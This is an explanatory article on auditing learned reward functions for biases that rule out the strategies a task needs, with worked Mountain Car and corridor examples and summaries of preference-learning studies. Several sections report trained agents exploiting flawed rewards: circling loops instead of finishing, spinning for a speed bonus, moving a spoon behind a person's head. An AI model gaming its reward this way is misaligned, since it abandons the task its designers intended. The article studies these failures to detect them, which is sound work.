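# Auditing learned reward functions for biases that rule out necessary strategies

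## Learned reward functions and how they can rule out a strategy

A learned reward function, or reward model, gives behavior a numerical score and is fitted to human judgments or demonstrations. Engineers use these functions to train systems for tasks whose goals nobody can specify exactly, such as driving considerately or answering a question helpfully. Training searches for the behavior that scores highest. If the function is systematically biased against steps that the only working strategy requires, the highest score can go to behavior that never completes the task. An audit is an inspection of the reward function itself for such biases, done before or independently of deploying a system trained on it.

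### States, actions and returns

Learned reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behavior by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual terms. At each step the system, called an agent, observes a state (the position and speed of a car, say) and takes an action. The action earns a reward, which is a single number, and leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions within it. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

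The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The long-run value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, and it can be high even when the immediate reward is negative. A policy that maximizes expected return will therefore take an action with a negative immediate reward if the later rewards are large enough.

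The true reward for a task is the score its designers would give if they could state exactly what they want. In a textbook problem, the designer writes the reward by hand. For most real tasks, the true reward exists only in the designers' judgment of particular cases, so they collect those judgments and fit a function to them.

### Fitting a reward to human choices

People find it fairly easy to say which of two stretches of behavior is better, but hard to score a single one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) extended learning from such comparisons to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and for each pair they picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare. On the robot tasks, 700 of these comparisons were enough to train robots that performed nearly as well as robots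 trained on the tasks' real reward.

The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) is the return of clip A under the learned reward. If two clips have equal returns, the formula predicts that judges will pick each one half the time. If one clip's return is higher by 1, it predicts that they will pick that clip 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. To fit the reward, engineers adjust the parameters of a neural network until the choices the judges actually made are as probable as possible under the formula.

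The judge compares whole clips, but the network scores single steps, and the fitting procedure has no information about which step earned the preference. The formula also uses only the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the fit to equal-length clips. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* rescales its learned rewards to an average of zero. The choice of constant does no harm if all episodes last equally long. But if an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, adding a positive constant to each step rewards the agent for staying away from the goal.

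Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that engineers fit the reward function to predict comparisons but use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can produce suboptimal policies. A small error that hardly affects the prediction of any one choice may recur at every step of an episode.

### What optimization does to a low-scoring response

For a language model, the state is the prompt and, in the simplest description, the action is the entire response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic three-step procedure: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and having the language model generate responses and optimizing it against the reward model's ratings.

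The last step usually includes a brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason: a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the model as it stood before this stage. The policy π maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the learned reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving.

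This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a few lines. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best choice. Physicists have long known the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory of the 2000s to the language-model literature, which largely rediscovered it.

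Because of the exponential, a modest reward deficit can make a strategy very rare. Suppose that a reference model asks the user a question in 30 percent of its responses to some prompt and answers directly in the rest, and that the reward model scores every question 0.5 lower than every direct answer. With β = 0.1, the odds of a question are multiplied by exp(−5), or about 1/148, so the share of questions falls from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent. With β = 0.05, it falls to about 2 in 100,000.

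Under this formula, every response that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. For a language model, a low reward therefore makes a strategy less likely without eliminating it, and β controls how much less likely. A response that the reference model never produces stays at probability zero whatever its reward, but the reward function doesn't cause that. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave the penalty out. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, so any reward deficit is enough to rule out a strategy.

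### A task that requires driving the wrong way

A language model seldom has only one way to do its job. Simple control problems sometimes do, and that makes the effect of a biased reward easier to see. The standard example is Mountain Car, a problem from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis in which a weak car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The current reference version is Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, part of a public library of test environments. The state consists of two numbers, the position x and the velocity v. The car can push left, coast or push right (a = −1, 0 or 1), and at each step

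v ← v + 0.001a − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x ← x + v

The 0.001 sets the engine's strength, and the cosine term is gravity along the slope. The car starts at rest between x = −0.6 and x = −0.4, near the valley floor, and the goal is at x = 0.5. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode stops after 200 steps if the car has not reached the goal.

An obvious plan is full throttle to the right, and a short energy calculation shows why it fails. Treat the small steps as continuous motion and start from rest at x = −0.5. The kinetic energy per unit of mass at any later point is the engine's work minus the energy spent on the climb:

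½v² = 0.001(x + 0.5) − (0.0025/3)(sin 3x + sin 1.5)

At x = −0.27 the right-hand side is almost zero, and at x = −0.26 it is negative, which is impossible for a squared speed. The car therefore stops at about −0.27, far short of the flag, and rolls back. The full climb from −0.5 to 0.5 takes about 0.00166 units of energy, but the engine supplies only 0.001 even if it pushes all the way.

The car has to get the missing energy from the other hill. The same formula with a different starting point shows that full throttle carries the car over the top if it starts from rest at about x = −0.85 or farther left, because it starts higher and the engine has a longer distance to push it. Reversing once at full throttle from −0.5 gets it only to about −0.83, so from there it has to drive right, left, then right again. From any starting position in the official range, a car that never moves left can do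 no better than full throttle to the right, which is not enough to reach the goal. Driving away from the goal is therefore a necessary strategy, meaning a pattern of behavior without which the task cannot succeed.

Under Gymnasium's reward, the best policy first drives away from the goal, because arriving sooner means fewer penalties. A reward learned from people might penalize reversing, for instance if the people judging short clips mistook it for an error.

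### When a reward excludes a strategy

A precise definition needs only the returns. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the learned reward. Let S be the set of policies that succeed at the task, by the designers' standard and not by the learned reward's. The learned reward excludes the necessary strategy when

the highest J(π) among policies in S < the highest J(π) among all policies.

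If this inequality holds, every policy that is optimal under the learned reward fails the task. The difference between the two sides is how much learned reward an agent would give up by succeeding at the task. The definition applies to a reward function in a particular task, with a given episode length and discount factor, because J depends on all of these. The same function can therefore rule out a strategy in one setting but not in another.

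An agent can also fail when the inequality does not hold, because the best policy under the reward may use the necessary strategy but the agent may never find it during training. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, studied this problem in a version of Mountain Car. They started the car at rest at −0.5, gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and moved the left wall from −1.2 to −1.7, which opens a deep trap on the far side of the valley. The best policy under this reward still builds momentum by reversing. But an agent receives no reward until it first reaches the goal, and the main obstacle to learning was finding the goal. They tested returning the car to its starting point at random moments during training. At moderate reset rates, the share of runs that learned to reach the goal within 200 steps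 rose earlier and stayed higher than without resets. With the wall in its usual place, the agents found the goal without resets, and resetting did not help.

Resetting changes which states the agent visits but not the reward. It can help an agent find a strategy that earns high reward, but it can't raise the reward of a strategy that the reward function rules out. A failure of search and a failure caused by the reward function may look identical from outside, with the car moving back and forth in the valley, but they need different fixes. More exploration or a better optimizer tends to fix a failure of search, but when the reward function rules out the necessary strategy, a better optimizer only leads the agent more reliably to the policy that fails.

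### The corridor

A smaller example shows exactly when exclusion begins. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2, and a locked door blocks the way into cell 4, the goal. The key is in cell 0, and the agent picks it up on arrival. In each episode, the agent presses left or right six times. The learned reward gives +b for pressing right, even against the locked door, −b for pressing left, and an extra G for reaching the goal. Without discounting, the two relevant plans compare as follows.

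| Step | Working plan | Reward | Always right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, to cell 1 | −b | right, to cell 3 | +b |
| 2 | left, to cell 0 (key) | −b | right, against the door | +b |
| 3 | right, to cell 1 | +b | right, against the door | +b |
| 4 | right, to cell 2 | +b | right, against the door | +b |
| 5 | right, to cell 3 | +b | right, against the door | +b |
| 6 | right, to cell 4 (goal) | +b + G | right, against the door | +b |
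| Return | | 2b + G | | 6b |

The working plan is the only sequence of six presses that reaches the goal, and no failing sequence earns more than 6b. So the learned reward rules out the trip to the key exactly when 6b > 2b + G, or b > G/4. With G = 1 and b = 0.2, the working plan earns 1.4 and pressing right every time earns 1.2. With b = 0.3, the working plan earns 1.6 and pressing right earns 1.8, so the best policy under the learned reward presses right for the whole episode and never opens the door.

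The judges' bias need not be strong to reach this threshold. At the threshold values, G = 1 and b = 0.25, the Bradley-Terry formula for one-step clips predicts that judges would prefer a press to the right over a press to the left 62 percent of the time, and the step into the goal over an ordinary press to the right 73 percent of the time. Neither figure looks alarming, and it is sensible that reaching the goal counts for more than direction. But the reward for reaching the goal is added only once, while the preference for the right applies at every step. The two plans differ on two of those steps by 2b each, and the total of 4b is enough to offset G. The mistake is easier to spot in whole episodes. At b = 0.3, the fitted reward predicts that judges would prefer the agent at the locked door to the agent at the goal 55 percent of the time, although no judge who saw both episodes to the end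 would prefer the locked door.

Discounting lets a smaller bias rule out the plan, because the agent is penalized for the detour before it collects G. With a discount factor γ, the plan is ruled out once b reaches γ⁵G / (2(1 + γ)). This threshold is G/4 for γ = 1 but about 0.16G for γ = 0.9, so an auditor who ignored the discount in the second case would wrongly pass biases between about 0.16G and G/4. Discounting also affects route choice outside corridors. Zhou and colleagues computed the best routes for an agent walking along a cliff edge in occasional wind, keeping the rewards fixed, and found that lower discount factors favored longer routes well away from the cliff, while higher ones favored shorter, riskier routes.

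### Why inspect the reward and not only the policy

The usual way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a bad result could mean either that the reward was wrong or that training failed to find a good policy for it. In the corridor, an agent that presses at random finds the working plan in one episode out of 64, so an agent stuck at the door after a short training run may never have seen the goal. Watching it for longer will not show whether b is above G/4, but an auditor can check this directly by reading b and G off the reward function.

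Engineers can also inspect a learned reward earlier. Michaud and colleagues want to detect whether it misrepresents people's preferences before anyone trains a policy on it, and certainly before anyone deploys that policy. Learning the reward separately makes this possible because, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe, engineers can then evaluate the reward model in isolation.

A more speculative argument is that rewards may be easier to understand than policies. Michaud and colleagues use an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns but knows where the car will end up. Objectives may likewise stay fairly simple while the means of achieving them grow more complicated, and Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen as agents become more capable. This is plausible for the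 corridor and Mountain Car, but less obvious for language, where the reward model is commonly a large neural network itself and has no b or G for an auditor to read. They also accept that auditors still need to watch the policy to catch failures of training.

The auditor also has to compare the returns of whole strategies, not just the rewards for single steps. Some changes to a reward, of which potential-based shaping is the best known, alter its values everywhere without changing the best policy. Even a real bias may be too weak to change it. At G = 1 and b = 0.2, the corridor's reward penalizes both steps toward the key. An auditor who looked only at single steps would flag the reward as ruling out the only plan that works, but a well-trained agent would still fetch the key.

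## How the biases get into the reward

The corridor example assumed a penalty for pressing left. In practice, such penalties come partly from how people judge behavior and partly from what the fitting procedure assumes about their judgments. Some of the resulting errors rule out the necessary strategy, while others only lower performance or slow learning. One of them, in its pure form, speeds learning up.

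### Judgments of quality read as reward

The Bradley-Terry fit assumes that people compare the rewards collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model and point out that it ignores where a clip begins and ends. In their example, an agent crosses a grid and loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps away from the goal, and another shows two steps toward it from the same cell. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will pick each clip half the time, although most people would surely pick the second.

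The alternative they propose, the regret model, assumes that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. In a task without chance events,

regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V*(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s onward. Suppose the clips start five steps from the goal, so V*(start) = −5. Two steps away from the goal leave the agent seven steps short, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Two steps toward it give −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. With negated regret in place of return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98 percent of choices will go to the clip that approaches the goal.

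To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to maximize the earnings of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the rewards fitted with it led to better driving.

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, the "reward" it learns is an estimate of the advantage. This is because the regret of a single step is the negative of its advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q*(s, a) is the best return obtainable after taking action a in state s. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when engineers train an agent on this estimate as if it were the reward.

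If the estimate is exact, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest possible return is 0 and only optimal policies achieve it. With a true reward of 1 for reaching the corridor's goal and 0 otherwise, the first step of the detour, pressing left, has an advantage of 0. The tempting first move, pressing right, has an advantage of −1, because too few presses then remain to fetch the key and come back. Using the advantage as a reward amounts to potential-based shaping, and it makes learning easier because each step's reward indicates whether the step was right. In gridworld tests by Knox and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the advantage than with the true reward.

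Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine the overall level of the estimate, and that level can change the agent's behavior. In the grid where each step has a reward of −1, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0. If we add a constant c to every step, this two-step loop earns 2c − 2. If c is below 1, the loop loses reward and the agent still heads straight for the goal. If c is above 1, an undiscounted agent can collect unlimited reward by stepping back and forth, so it does better by never reaching the goal.

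Knox and colleagues found the same dependence on loops across 1,080 training runs. Agents avoided ending the episode when at least one loop earned positive reward, and ended it when every loop lost reward. Whether this hurt performance depended on whether the task required finishing. Performance improved considerably when the training clips also showed the agent sitting in the finished state, which helps set the level of the learned scores, but the best action's score still wasn't exactly 0 in every state. So mistaking advantage for reward makes a strategy easier to learn if the scores are at the right level, but can rule it out if they aren't.

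Judges can also exclude a necessary strategy more directly, by marking it down. The regret model assumes that people recognize good play when they see it, and the delivery study acknowledges that this will be less true where the judges have less expertise. A judge who doesn't know that the engine in Mountain Car is too weak to drive straight up the hill will mark down reversing, and correcting the level of the fitted reward won't remove that penalty. A labeling rule can have the same effect, for example if it marks down a step in written reasoning that corrects an earlier error.

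One response is to change how people judge instead of changing the algorithm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried showing people each clip's partial return or regret, training them to use one of the two, and rewording the question. The first two methods brought people's judgments close to the preference model the experimenters wanted, while the effect of rewording varied with the setting. But showing these values requires knowing the true reward, and people did not always apply their training to a new task.

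For language models the confusion has mattered less. Engineers usually compare single responses and then train the model to maximize the score of each response separately, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues observe that this is also the right way to use an advantage function, by choosing the action with the highest advantage without summing advantages over time. Training that sums such scores over a long conversation would remove this protection.

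### Rewards for staying and rewards for quitting

The wrong level can also come from people's habits. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive in Mountain Car by giving reward and punishment as they watched. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

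This generosity becomes a problem when reaching the goal ends the episode and, with it, the supply of reward. Suppose an agent can go around some loop that earns 0.5 per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

An agent that can circle next to the goal will finish only if the reward for arriving is more than 50. The threshold drops to 5 at a discount factor of 0.9, and without discounting no finite reward is enough. Knox and Stone had earlier named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

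To test this, Knox and Stone took reward models fitted to 19 of the Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents on them with various discount factors. Without discounting, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, with the car still short of the goal after 400 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 models produced that result. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and each drove in a circuit. These agents collected more predicted human reward than the agents that reached the goal, so they had not failed to learn.

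The 19 trainers had worked with agents that maximized only immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with more farsighted ones. A second experiment therefore had people train gridworld agents that used the discount factor being tested. Many trainers adapted, and most of those with farsighted agents gave mostly punishment. But 35 of the 42 resulting reward models still contained at least one loop with positive total reward, including half of those from trainers who gave mostly punishment. Under any of those 35 models, an optimal agent that doesn't discount would never reach the goal.

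A low discount factor avoids the loops, and Knox and Stone recommend it for tasks that end at a goal. But in a task like the corridor, it also lets a smaller bias rule out the detour. They had more success when they removed the ending. The agent returned to the start after reaching the goal and kept earning, so finishing no longer ended its reward. Agents could then learn well at a discount factor of 0.99. When they later blocked the usual route, 9 of 19 successfully trained agents found another way to the goal, whereas no agent trained with a factor below 0.9 did.

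Adversarial imitation learning produces the same problem without any human generosity, and it also produces the opposite problem. A classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert's demonstration rather than from the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps with higher D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. The usual software gives zero reward after an episode ends, so the sign of the reward alone can determine what the agent does.

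Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the positive case with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, because it makes up half the steps of both. The final step gets 2/3, because it makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's. The step back gets 0, since the expert never takes it. In natural logarithms the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99:

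expert's path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

path with the loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert would never do, but the lowest reward this formula can give is zero. The agent therefore receives no penalty for the detour and can collect the first reward twice.

When the reward is log D, a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls can score higher by falling than by walking. If the robot walks so well that the discriminator can't tell it from the expert, D is 1/2 at every step. Each step then earns log(1/2) ≈ −0.69, and walking forever at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth about −69. Falling immediately earns one bad score and then nothing. Even if D for the fall were 0.01, that score would be only −4.6. Unless D for the fall is below about 10⁻³⁰, the reward's negative sign rules out staying upright,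 even for a robot that walks as well as the expert.

Experiments show how much the reward's sign can affect behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that output 1/2 for everything. The positive formula turned this into a constant reward for staying upright, and the robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. On tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. A formula that allows both signs did not fully solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents learn to end episodes early.

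Their remedy is to have the discriminator score the finished state too, so that reaching an end the expert also reaches can earn reward after the episode is over. With this change, the arm learned both block tasks quickly. Making every reward negative would also remove positive loops, but Knox and Stone reject this because it treats every ending as a success.

### Means treated as ends

A reward function can mistakenly reward a useful intermediate state as though it were the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) introduce this problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream, either for the taste or to be healthy. The vegetables are an end in themselves only if the person chooses them for the taste. The paper then constructs a task in which slightly confusing means with ends produces the worst possible behavior.

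The task has three states and runs forever, and the agent's score is its average reward per step. In the common state, where the reward is 0, trying to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success leads to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves, and the worst stays at the instrumental goal for an average reward of −1.

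The learned reward is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V*, the long-run benefit of being in a state:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here β is the degree of confusion. The table gives the figures for ε = 0.01, M = 100 and β = 0.05, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
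| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The learned reward looks nearly right, with the terminal goal still worth about 25 times as much as the instrumental one. But an agent that collects the large reward then spends about 100 steps in the common state, so its average learned reward is about 1.0 per step, against 3.9 for staying at the instrumental goal. With these figures, staying earns more learned reward for any β above about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed degree of confusion, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every optimal policy under the learned reward earns the minimum of −1.

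Ordinary preference learning could also produce this confusion between reward and value. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and consider how promising the resulting states are, while the algorithm assumes they consider only immediate reward. With unlimited data, the fitted reward then equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state task with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1.01. Comparisons of longer clips would instead give a mixture of reward and value.

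An exact advantage also comes from judges who think ahead, but it is harmless because it penalizes the agent for failing to make progress. A reward equal to value instead rewards the agent again at every step it spends in a promising place. In the example above, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −1.97, and moving on has an advantage of 0.

In this example, the extra reward completely rules out the necessary strategy, but only because the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to occupy repeatedly. If the agent could pass through the stepping stone only once per trip, the extra reward would help guide it toward the goal. The theorem covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to fit their definition only loosely.

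They find the same pattern in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent received learned reward for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely. It had learned most of the necessary strategy, and the reward ruled out only the remaining steps.

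### Spurious features and thin data

Even error-free preference labels can contain too little information to determine the right reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so the labels had no human bias. For each task, they fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons, trained one policy on that reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies under both rewards. In each pair in the table, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first.

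| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned-return column shows that the learned reward scored the worse policy higher in each task, so the optimizer was correctly maximizing the reward it was given. This is strong evidence of exclusion, but not quite proof, because Tien and colleagues compared only one set of successful policies per task, and another set might score higher. The feeding robot also still succeeded in 60 percent of its attempts, so in that task the reward degraded the strategy without eliminating it.

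The feeding error arose because nearly all the example trajectories brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative when the spoon is behind it. A sensible reward would be −|d|, but −d fits the examples almost as well, because d is almost never negative in them. At d = 10 both give −10. At d = −10, −|d| still gives −10 but −d gives +10, so the robot gets more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories, so they gave little sign of the mistake.

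The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Its training data contained a slight correlation between high joint speed and high reward, so the fitted reward included a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly mattered at the speeds in the data, but a fast enough spin could earn a bonus larger than the reward for reaching the target. Removing the inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, drastically improved the policy. This did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was one that the true reward depended on.

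Missing inputs can do as much damage as extra ones. In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, and success fell from 97 to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

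More data and larger networks did not reliably help, and for scratching neither produced a successful policy. Adding an input indicating whether a proper scratch had just occurred did help, even though the network could in principle have computed this from its existing inputs. Simulated judging errors made the policies worse while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high, and some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5 percent.

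### What judges believe the agent can do

Whether a risky maneuver is a good idea depends on the skill of whoever attempts it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long one well inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but may be fatal for a clumsy one, so a judge comparing the two has to guess how well the car will drive after training. The paper's preference model modifies the regret model by replacing the best possible behavior with the behavior the judge expects from the agent.

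A wrong guess about the agent's later choices can do harm whether it is too pessimistic or too optimistic. In a simplified version of the choice, the safe action earns 0, while the risky one leads to a second decision that gains 10 if the agent chooses correctly and loses 10 if it doesn't. A judge who expects a mistake 60 percent of the time values the risky action at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 and prefers the safe one. If the trained agent would always choose correctly, the judge has ruled out a gain of 10. An overconfident judge makes the opposite error and sends a clumsy agent onto the cliff road. Of the two, only the pessimistic judge can rule out a necessary strategy, for instance when only the cliff road reaches the destination in time.

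Dandekar and colleagues used simulated judges to test the effect of wrong beliefs in a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs. Some agents made random moves a fixed share of the time, and the judges' assumptions about that share could be right or wrong. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.9 with a judge who knew this and 1.7 with a judge who assumed 30 percent random moves. When half the moves were random, the return was −7.4 with an accurate judge and −8.5 with one who assumed no random moves. But at 10 percent random moves, the accurate judge led to a lower return, 1.5 compared with 3.1 for the judge who assumed none. Wrong beliefs sometimes lowered performance, but none of these results shows that a strategy became unprofitable. The experiment also trained the policy directly from preferences, so it had no separate reward function to inspect.

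The human evidence concerns an earlier step, whether beliefs change the labels at all. Participants watched pairs of simulated driving clips, one faster and one more cautious, and said which they preferred. Before this, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who saw the crashes leaned more toward cautious driving than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the no-video group. Dandekar and colleagues did not train a car on these answers. Retraining would be needed to tell whether a shift of this size would make a car avoid a maneuver it needs or only learn it more slowly.

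## Plotting the reward over states

If a learned reward depends on only one or two numbers, an auditor can compute it at many states and plot the whole reward as a curve or a heatmap. For Mountain Car this takes a fraction of a second, and a penalty for reversing would appear as a dip in the curve or a dark patch in the heatmap. A complete plot is impossible for a walking robot or a camera image, so the auditor has to choose which part of the reward to look at.

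### How to draw the picture

The auditor first lists the reward function's inputs and picks the ones to plot. In the version of Mountain Car that *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, these are position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. A hundred values of each make a grid of 10,000 states. The auditor evaluates the reward at every grid point and colors the point by the result. The grid points are about 0.018 apart in position and 0.0014 apart in velocity, so the plot can miss any feature narrower than that.

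The auditor then overlays the states from the data used to fit the reward. In regions without data, the colors show only how the function extrapolates. In the robot feeding task described earlier, an overlay would have shown almost no examples with the spoon behind the mouth, where the learned reward was wrong. Some methods extrapolate as an explicit step. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recovers a reward for a car on a hill from demonstrations, then gives each unvisited state-action pair a weighted average of the rewards of nearby visited pairs. On a heatmap, these filled-in regions look as smooth and definite as the rest.

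Last, the auditor marks the states that a successful trajectory must cross. With position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical, a successful car starting from −0.5 traces a widening spiral. The car first moves right, then passes back through the valley at negative velocity, turns around high on the left slope, and crosses the valley again at high positive velocity on its way to the flag. Every successful trajectory passes through the lower half of the plot, where the car is moving left.

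If reward is low along that stretch, the auditor has to calculate whether the reward at the flag makes up for it. *Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Dual Kernels* (2020), for example, uses a custom Mountain Car reward that favors being close to the flag and as nearly stationary as possible. A car reversing at speed is neither close to the flag nor stationary, but it has to reverse to reach the flag. A lopsided heatmap can also be harmless if the lopsidedness comes from potential-based shaping.

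### States, actions and transitions

The number of heatmaps an auditor needs depends on the reward function's inputs. Mountain Car needs one heatmap if the reward depends only on the state, or three if it also depends on the action, one each for pushing left, coasting and pushing right. Some reward functions take a transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, draw such rewards for a ten-by-ten gridworld by dividing each square into five parts. A circle in the middle shows the reward for staying, and four triangles show the rewards for leaving in each direction.

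A plot with too few variables can hide a bias. Suppose a learned reward for Mountain Car gives −1 per step and subtracts another p whenever the car moves left faster than 0.01. An auditor who plots the reward against position, with velocity set to 0, sees a flat line at −1. Suppose also that a successful trip takes 120 steps, and the car moves left faster than 0.01 in 30 of them. That trip earns −120 − 30p, whereas a car that stays near the valley floor for the full 200 steps earns −200. If no successful trip earns more, the reward rules out success once p exceeds 80/30, or about 2.7. A heatmap over position and velocity would show the penalty as a dark band covering all leftward speeds above 0.01.

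Learned rewards do depend on velocity in practice. Tao and Cao (2020), in *Learn to Exceed*, fitted a neural network reward to demonstrations of Mountain Car and plotted it over position and velocity. The reward was nonzero only near the flag, where it rose with the car's speed. This seems reasonable, since a faster car is more likely to get over the top, but a plot over position alone could not have shown it.

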